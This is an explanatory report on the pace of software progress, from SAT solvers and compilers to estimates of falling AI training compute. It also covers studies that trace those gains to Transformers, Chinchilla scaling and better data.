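A direct comparison on equal hardware avoids these estimates. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rated 204 points below the later Rybka 4.1 on an equivalent computer, so software was still improving a good deal. But after decades of steady gains, nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 seemed to come in one jump. (Some of the apparent jumps probably came from changes in how one rating list did its calculations.)

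A steady gain of 50 Elo points a year is exponential growth only in the odds of winning. In factoring, computing power grew 10,000-fold over two decades, while the largest number anyone had factored grew by only about 5.5 digits a year.

Compilers are the slowest case. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and can rearrange those instructions to run faster. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested measuring the gain by running a set of programs with these optimisations on and then off. He assumed that the optimised programs would run about four times faster, and that this had taken 36 years of research. On those assumptions, compiler optimisation doubled program speed every 18 years, or improved it by about 4% a year, while hardware was improving by roughly 60% a year.

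Programmers jokingly call this Proebsting's law, but it is a rough estimate that assumes a constant doubling time without testing for one. It is still informative because better compilers, like faster chips, speed up almost any program. The large gains in linear programming and search trees each helped with one kind of problem. Compiler improvements applied the most widely, but they came much more slowly than hardware improvements.

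### Old solvers on new machines

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "A or B, and not both" is satisfiable because A can be true and B false. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check circuits for errors.

SAT competitions provide unusually good data because different years reuse some of the same problems. Grace examined 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011, and found that the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. It fell by 13% a year in the first two years and 36% a year in the next two, although a change of computer may explain a little of the difference. Times fell faster on harder problems, by 24% a year on those that had initially taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% a year on those that had initially taken less than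 a second.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared software and hardware directly. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
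| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new computer. But when Fichte and colleagues counted the problems that at least one solver in a group could finish, the total was 124 for both combinations. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows why nobody can divide the gain exactly between hardware and software. Better hardware alone added 27 solved problems and better software alone added 41, but both together added 138. Part of the reason is that programmers write solvers for the computers of their day. MapleSat19, the best solver on the new computer, was the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. The table also can't show whether progress was exponential, because the number of solved problems can't exceed 200 and many different curves fit two dates.

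Other results from the experiment suggest that much of the progress came from one change in method. Until the late 1990s, most solvers guessed values one at a time and went back when they reached a contradiction. Newer solvers also work out why each contradiction arose and add a rule that prevents them from repeating the mistake, a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Donald Knuth had programmed both methods in the same style, which makes them easy to compare. On the 2019 computer, the older method solved 4 problems and the CDCL solver solved 98. The older method solved 45 when another program simplified the problems first, so CDCL was not the only important idea.

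### The 3-SAT result of October 2026

In October 2026 AI systems made a theoretical advance on SAT that did not follow from any earlier trend. It concerned 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2^n steps. By August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best known method had reduced this to about 1.307^n, and researchers were still lowering the 1.307 by tiny amounts. For 100 variables, that method takes about 400 billion steps, while trying every combination takes more than 10^30.

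At 1.307^n, the work doubles with every 2.6 extra variables. A better algorithm might raise that number to 5 or 50, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, no algorithm could raise it beyond some fixed limit. Extrapolating the record would have suggested a base slightly below 1.307, which was consistent with the hypothesis.

OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain that the number of steps the AI's algorithm takes has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. As formulas get longer, the number of extra variables needed to double the work increases without limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October without human input. Both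 results have computer-checked proofs.

This has large consequences for theorists, who had relied on the hypothesis to show that many problems are hard. For example, it implied that the obvious way to find a group of k people who all know one another in a large network is close to the best possible. Such conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. The new algorithm doesn't help with every hard problem, though. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

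OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, one of the three researchers behind the time leap experiment, calculated that it starts to do better than trying every combination at 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Some researchers hoped to find a version that works on real problems, but Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that it will never beat CDCL. A survey of theoretical improvements like Sherry and Thompson's would therefore count the algorithm as one of the biggest advances in the history of SAT, even though it would not change the results if the time leap experiment were repeated.

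Methods for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing, also improved sharply that autumn and then reached a limit. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In August 2026 Google DeepMind lowered the best known exponent to just under 2.3712, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. According to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), OpenAI had proved by the end of November that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can achieve a lower exponent. Methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers might still do better.

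OpenAI released its 2.25 result and hundreds of others on a single day. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) judged in *Open No More* that the release contained more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades combined, although the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. Nobody could have forecast that day from the average rate of improvement in earlier decades.

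### Faster at the same problems

The record gives little support to the idea that software in general improves exponentially, although Kurzweil was right that it had not stood still, and linear programming kept up with Moore's law for 16 years. Even where software improved quickly, the gains were in speed. By Bixby's average, a model that took the 1988 version of CPLEX 55 minutes took the 2004 version one second on the same computer. The 2004 version was still a program for linear programming, and a person still had to turn the factory's situation into equations first. Extra speed sometimes makes a new use possible, as when a search-tree problem that would have outlasted the universe takes a few seconds. But it didn't enable any of these programs to solve a kind of problem they weren't written for.

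## How fast is the computing needed to train an AI model falling?

By most estimates, the compute needed to train an AI model to a given test score has fallen severalfold a year, much faster than the computation that most conventional algorithms require. But the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and none shows that the pace has been steady.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

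Suppose the best methods of 2020 needed 10²² FLOP to train a model that scored 60% on a test, and the best methods of 2022 needed 10²¹. The newer methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 10, because a developer using the old methods would need ten times the compute to reach the same score. A tenfold gain in two years means the required compute halved about every seven months.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain, counted from a base year. If a developer in 2022 uses the new methods and 3 × 10²² FLOP, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is 30 times the original 10²² FLOP, with a factor of 3 from more hardware and a factor of 10 from better software.

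The calculation assumes that the new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. In the example, researchers observed the saving only at a score of 60%. If nobody trained a model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, nobody knows what score the old methods would have reached with that much compute.

Most papers on this subject use "algorithmic progress" to mean everything that lowers the required compute. That includes better training data, so they measure software progress in the broad sense.

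### Early estimates from image recognition

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured the gain for image recognition. Their baseline was AlexNet, the best program of 2012 at naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They re-created popular open-source models from later years and measured how much compute it took to train each one to AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

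Hernandez and Brown also found much faster progress in translation. A 2017 model matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved about every six months.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu returned to image recognition in 2022, fitting a statistical formula to published results rather than retraining models. They estimated that the required compute halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, as 4 to 25 months. If compute requirements halve every 4 months, they fall eightfold a year; if they halve every 25 months, they fall by less than a third a year.

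### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applied the statistical approach to text and became the standard reference on the subject. The researchers collected results from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. Each had been scored on at least one of three tests of how well a model predicts the next word, two based on Wikipedia and one on an older collection of text called Penn Treebank.

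The analysis starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. The researchers added terms for the passage of time:

error = E + A / (N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(q(Y − Y₀)))^β

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the amount of training text, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a base year. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two terms with e raise the model's effective size and its effective amount of data by a fixed percentage each year. For example, if p is 0.1, a model published in 2021 performs as though it had about 10% more parameters than an otherwise identical model from 2020.

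The compute needed to train a model is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q and the compute needed halves every 0.69 / (p + q) years. In the first version of the paper, the central estimates work out to about 0.06 for p and 0.90 for q, which gives a halving time of about 8.7 months. The published figure, the median from many resamplings of the data, was 8.4 months, a fall of nearly two-thirds every year.

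The fit estimates the sum of p and q much more precisely than it estimates either one. Neither p nor q alone was statistically significantly different from zero. When the researchers resampled the data, a higher estimate of one usually came with a lower estimate of the other.

The two versions of the paper give quite different uncertainty ranges. The abstract of the first version reports a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The abstract of *Algorithmic progress in language models* as it appeared at the NeurIPS conference reports a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, although a 90% interval should normally be narrower. The main reason is that the abstracts report different calculations. The researchers had compared many variants of their formula. The earlier interval comes from the one variant they preferred, while the later one pools the results of all the variants shown and so includes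 doubt about which formula is right. For the preferred variant alone, the conference version gives a halving time of 6.1 months and an interval of 3.3 to 11.3. (The data also changed between versions. Epoch AI adds that Parker Whitfill, an economist, found a bug in the code, but that it made little difference.)

The wider interval is the better guide because nobody knows which variant is right. A halving time of 7.5 months, the middle of the pooled results, implies that compute requirements fell about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. A halving time of 22 months implies only a 30-fold fall, and one of 2 months implies a fall of 18 million billion-fold. The researchers were sceptical of the fastest rates.

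The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, though people often quote it as a measurement. The researchers found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also wrote that they had no compelling evidence that applying every modern innovation to a very small model could cut a large model's training compute by that much.

### Newer estimates

Predicting the next word on Wikipedia is a narrow test. The 2024 paper also covered only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. It left out post-training, when developers later teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. More recent estimates use tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and capture at least some of the gains from post-training.

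The Rosetta Stone paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates that software progress is equivalent to using about six times as much compute every year. Ho and colleagues first compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in a family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so the differences between them show the effect of extra compute alone. On average, ten times the compute raised a model's capability score by about 0.39 units. The researchers then looked at the best models from all developers and subtracted the progress that extra compute explained. They credited the remaining progress, about 0.30 units a year, to software. Dividing this by 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute gives about 0.77 tenfold increases a year, or a factor of about six.

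The weak point is the figure of 0.39, because the three model families give different values for it. The original Llama models imply that compute requirements fall fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the models with the most efficient software instead of the most capable ones.

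In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found much faster progress. Scher took the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The table shows some of the results from the full post.

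| Score level | Period | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median of all the lines was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted most was about 60-fold. He forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

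Scher specified that he was measuring catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an ability with less compute after someone first achieves it. A different measure is how quickly better software would improve the best models if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up may be easier, because later developers know that the goal is possible and can use an existing model's output as training data. A 60-fold rate of catch-up therefore doesn't show that the best software becomes 60 times more efficient each year, and claims about growing intelligence depend mostly on the best software.

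A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such scattered results showed the method to be unreliable, and suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the high average. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted the correction, and also predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year, close to Scher's own expectation.

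Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found a slower rate with a much larger dataset in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They analysed 809 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the required compute 7.5-fold, or between three- and fourfold a year, between a period centred on early 2023 and one centred on late 2024. On a test of difficult mathematics, it cut the required compute 11-fold.

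Anson Ho reviewed this literature in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the computing needed for all training, including post-training, falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He warned that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
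| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 between score levels |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3- to 4-fold | not given |
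| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Work from later in 2026 has not narrowed the range. In August *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, still cited estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In October Tadepalli averaged four estimates and got about 2.5-fold. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because half the weight in the average is given to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. Tadepalli also notes that his sources differ by an order of magnitude.

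### Drawing lines and fitting formulas

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. Some researchers draw a line through the few most efficient models at a given score, as Scher did. Others fit a formula to every model they can find, as Ho and Besiroglu did in 2024.

Drawing a line through data points requires few assumptions, but a single model can change the result a lot. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that software improves fivefold every month, or about 240-million-fold a year. More likely, xAI was already less efficient than OpenAI.

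The models on such a line are also exceptional, because each of them set a record. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company and after allowing for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th. When efficiency varies that much, the record for least compute tends to fall as more companies release more models, even if the typical model does not improve. In their data, the smallest amount of compute that reached a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers in about two years, and 8,000-fold with small developers included. Their fitted formula, applied to much the same period, gives only a 7.5-fold gain from progress that everyone shared.

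Fitted formulas use far more data, but they can give inaccurate results when their assumptions are wrong. The 2024 formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software, although some plainly have better methods than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, because companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

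If the company with the best methods also trains on the most data, the formula attributes some of the gain from its methods to the data, so it underestimates software progress. The formula can also err in the other direction. If the company with the best methods builds a better model with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival uses a huge amount and still gets a mediocre one, data looks less useful than it is. The formula then overestimates how much of the general improvement came from software. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper. A true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, although he cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much developers differ.

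There is some evidence that the 2024 paper overestimates the rate of progress. The formula's β determines how much extra data helps. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The fit also found that better software reduced the data-related part of a model's error by about 3.5% a year. To get the same reduction by adding data, a developer would need 2.5 times as much if β is 0.04, but only 10% more if β is 0.37. Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that the paper may overstate the rate of progress about ninefold, in which case a halving time of eight months would really be six years.

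Whitfill grants that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason, according to the 2024 paper, is the range of model sizes, since most of the models it studied fall in a range where rival scaling laws have similar slopes. A six-year halving time is also hard to reconcile with more direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates that software improved two- to fivefold a year. Because the two models used similar amounts of compute, the formula's difficulty in separating compute from software matters much less here, though this is only one pair of models.

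### Missing compute and familiar tests

Many companies don't disclose how much compute they use to train a model, so researchers using either method have to estimate it or leave the model out. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but Scher had no reliable figure for its compute. Including it would probably have made one of his steepest lines flatter. People inside the companies have better information but seldom publish it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

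The largest gap in the evidence is post-training. Epoch AI reports that, in its study of early reasoning models, Ho and Berg (2025) found a gain on science and mathematics tests equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute. This large gain came from one change in method, and too few companies publish their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a yearly rate. Reasoning models also do more calculation each time they answer a question, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is computation that has moved from training to use.

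Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, which makes the compute needed to reach a given score fall faster than the compute needed for the underlying ability. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because some of the improvement carries over to tasks outside the benchmarks.

### Has the rate been constant?

Even a perfect estimate of the average halving time would not show that progress was exponential. As with conventional algorithms, a few large leaps can give the same average as steady improvement, and the 2024 formula assumes a constant yearly rate.

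To check whether the rate had changed, the researchers split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated the halving time before and after each split. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that progress was faster after the split in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The researchers saw no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but said their data were too sparse to detect a smaller one.

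In other formulas, α and β change over time, so the benefit of better software depends on model size. These fitted almost as well as the preferred formula. If one of them is right, there is no single halving time, because large and small models gain at different rates.

The newer estimates are mostly higher than the older ones, which could mean that progress has sped up, as Ho considers possible. But the older estimates come from image recognition and text prediction, while the newer ones come from broad benchmarks and partly include post-training, so the estimates could have risen even if progress had not sped up. Mertens and colleagues' rate for 2022 to 2025 is close to Ho and Besiroglu's rate for 2012 to 2023.

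The evidence for a large total gain is much stronger than the evidence for a steady rate. Hernandez and Brown directly measured a 44-fold fall in the compute needed, and several later datasets suggest further falls of severalfold a year. None of them covers the same test, with known compute, for long enough to show whether the halving time is constant or shrinks, grows or jumps. Whitfill suggests running experiments instead of relying on the models that companies happened to train. Researchers would train models with old and new methods on the same amounts of compute to measure how much each change in method contributes and whether its benefit grows with scale.

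## Do the efficiency gains come from new ideas, better data or larger scale?

Language models from different years have surprisingly similar designs, even though the compute needed to reach a given score falls severalfold every year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At his best guess of tenfold progress a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. He doubts that the few differences between their algorithms could explain a gain that large.

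### Removing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace the gains to particular innovations. It tries to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from historical language models.

They began with a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

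| Modern component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each training adjustment | under 1.05-fold |

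None of these changes doubled the model's efficiency, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, instead of the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, and measured a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, instead of the expected 21.7-fold.

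They explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. A different analysis of the same training runs gives 2.7-fold instead of 1.33-fold and 5.9-fold instead of 7.9-fold, but both are still well below the predictions.

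Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for innovations they had not tested, including a threefold gain from better datasets. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

The size of the experiments may explain much of the missing factor. Some innovations save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers seems to be one of them.

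An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time. It has a fixed amount of memory, and switches called gates control what it keeps, adds and discards after each word. To continue "The keys that my neighbour left on the kitchen table last night" with "are" rather than "is", it must retain the plural "keys" through ten more words. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a record of every earlier word. A mechanism called attention calculates how relevant each of those words is, so the model can use "keys" directly. Transformers can also process all the words of a training text at once, which makes good use of modern chips.

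Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted a formula to the best results at each level of compute, C:

error − 1.9 = A / C^α

The 1.9 is the unavoidable part of the error, and A is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

To match a Transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage is roughly 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 90-fold at 10¹⁸ and 3,000-fold at 10²². The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Later refinements hardly changed the exponent, since a Transformer with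 four 2017-style components already had an α of 0.089.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other strongly scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, using a model called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow at about the same rate, so that ten times the compute increases each roughly 3.2 times. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the two methods perform about equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the Chinchilla method is better above that.

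The table shows the full accounting at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the analysis | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. For example, two successive tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, so each counts as half. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and one of them largely corrected a mistake that developers had made for two years.

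The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into units, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference. But for small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

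### Exponential against one reference, flat against another

If efficiency gains depend on scale, it is harder to call software progress exponential. Suppose a company never changes its Transformer design but trains it with ten times more compute each year, starting at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the company's first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 90-fold | none |
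| 2 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 220-fold | none |
| 3 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 540-fold | none |
| 4 | 10²¹ FLOP | 1,300-fold | none |

The company's software improves exponentially, by a factor of 2.4 a year, when it is compared with the LSTM, but it doesn't improve at all when it is compared with the company's own first design. Both columns are correct, and nobody at the company had a new idea after year 1. The growth in the third column comes entirely from hardware.

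Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of Transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Forethought, a research organisation, used figures from the first version of the paper to estimate how much the efficiency gains depend on growing compute. It estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. The switch to Transformers accounts for almost all of that 155-fold gain, so even the slower rate is an average over one large jump. The comparison matters for takeoff scenarios in which software improves while hardware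 stays fixed.

### Extrapolating from small models

All these large numbers depend on extending curves far beyond the experiments. The largest LSTMs tested had about 20 million parameters and used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the estimates apply to models that used 100,000 times more compute. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than Gundlach and colleagues measured, the total gain could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range assumes the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without this assumption, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, since it held in every variation the researchers tried.

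The LSTM's exponent may also be too low because developers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings have improved other old methods. Plain gradient descent, long thought to be much worse than newer rules for training Transformers, nearly caught up in one study when the model adjusted its parameters after very small batches of text. Earlier comparisons of architectures also gave conflicting results. One study of translation found little difference in how fast errors fell as data grew, while a study of speech models found a steeper fall for Transformers than for LSTMs.

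The accounting may miss a third scale-dependent innovation. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of many sub-networks run for each word, so the model can have many parameters with little calculation. Gundlach and colleagues credited this design with at most a twofold gain at any scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the gain grows with compute, passing sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. They tested the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one on the same text, and the first did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

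Scale dependence is a weaker explanation of recent progress. Nearly all leading language models since 2018 have been Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't have caused recent gains, and developers have known about the Chinchilla recipe since 2022. Yet Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, after allowing for differences in model compute. Other studies don't show how much scale matters. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the rate of progress depends on the amount of compute, so they assumed it didn't. Anson Ho notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily.

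### The case for better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Qwen3 performs far better, though its architecture and training setup are nearly the same. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection that included a lot of synthetic data (text written by other AI models), much of it mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

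Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who takes an exam unprepared, and the other model to a child with the same aptitude who does better because their parents have prepared them for it since birth. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but tests don't cover that. If Millidge is right, part of the measured efficiency gain applies only to the kinds of task that developers prepare their models for.

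He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenues of around $1 billion, and he believes most of that came from large AI developers. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and relies on experience in the field.

Some evidence fits Millidge's view. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's Phi models learn largely from synthetic text, and Millidge cites them as an example of better data.

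But synthetic data can make a model look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the final model, not the compute used for the larger model that wrote the text. The same applies to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. According to Epoch AI, a 2019 model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include training the original. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one so far. It also can't explain all the efficiency gains, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

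Millidge proposed a direct test: training old and new model designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

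The two gains would multiply to 44-fold. Here too, the measured gain from changing both was well short of that, at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Progress was also unsteady, since a later collection called the Pile did much worse on these tests than the 2019 one.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Many changes to model design keep large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. These changes let developers use more compute, a benefit that small experiments measuring compute savings don't capture. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and the later stages of training, so their results are weak evidence about the most recent models.

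Their result for data might not hold at larger scales. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but large models that trained for long enough did best on the raw text. Some large models even improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order. Small models waste some of their limited capacity on poor text, while large ones can learn something useful from it. For a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the researchers predict that raw text could give better results than filtered text from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of the largest current training runs, so filtering should remain useful for some time.

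Larger experiments support this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests by Nvidia on models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, using nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Models trained on three modern collections of web text had average scores of 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The seven-point spread was larger than the gain from the new architecture that the paper was written to test.

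### Byrnes's breakdown of "algorithmic progress"

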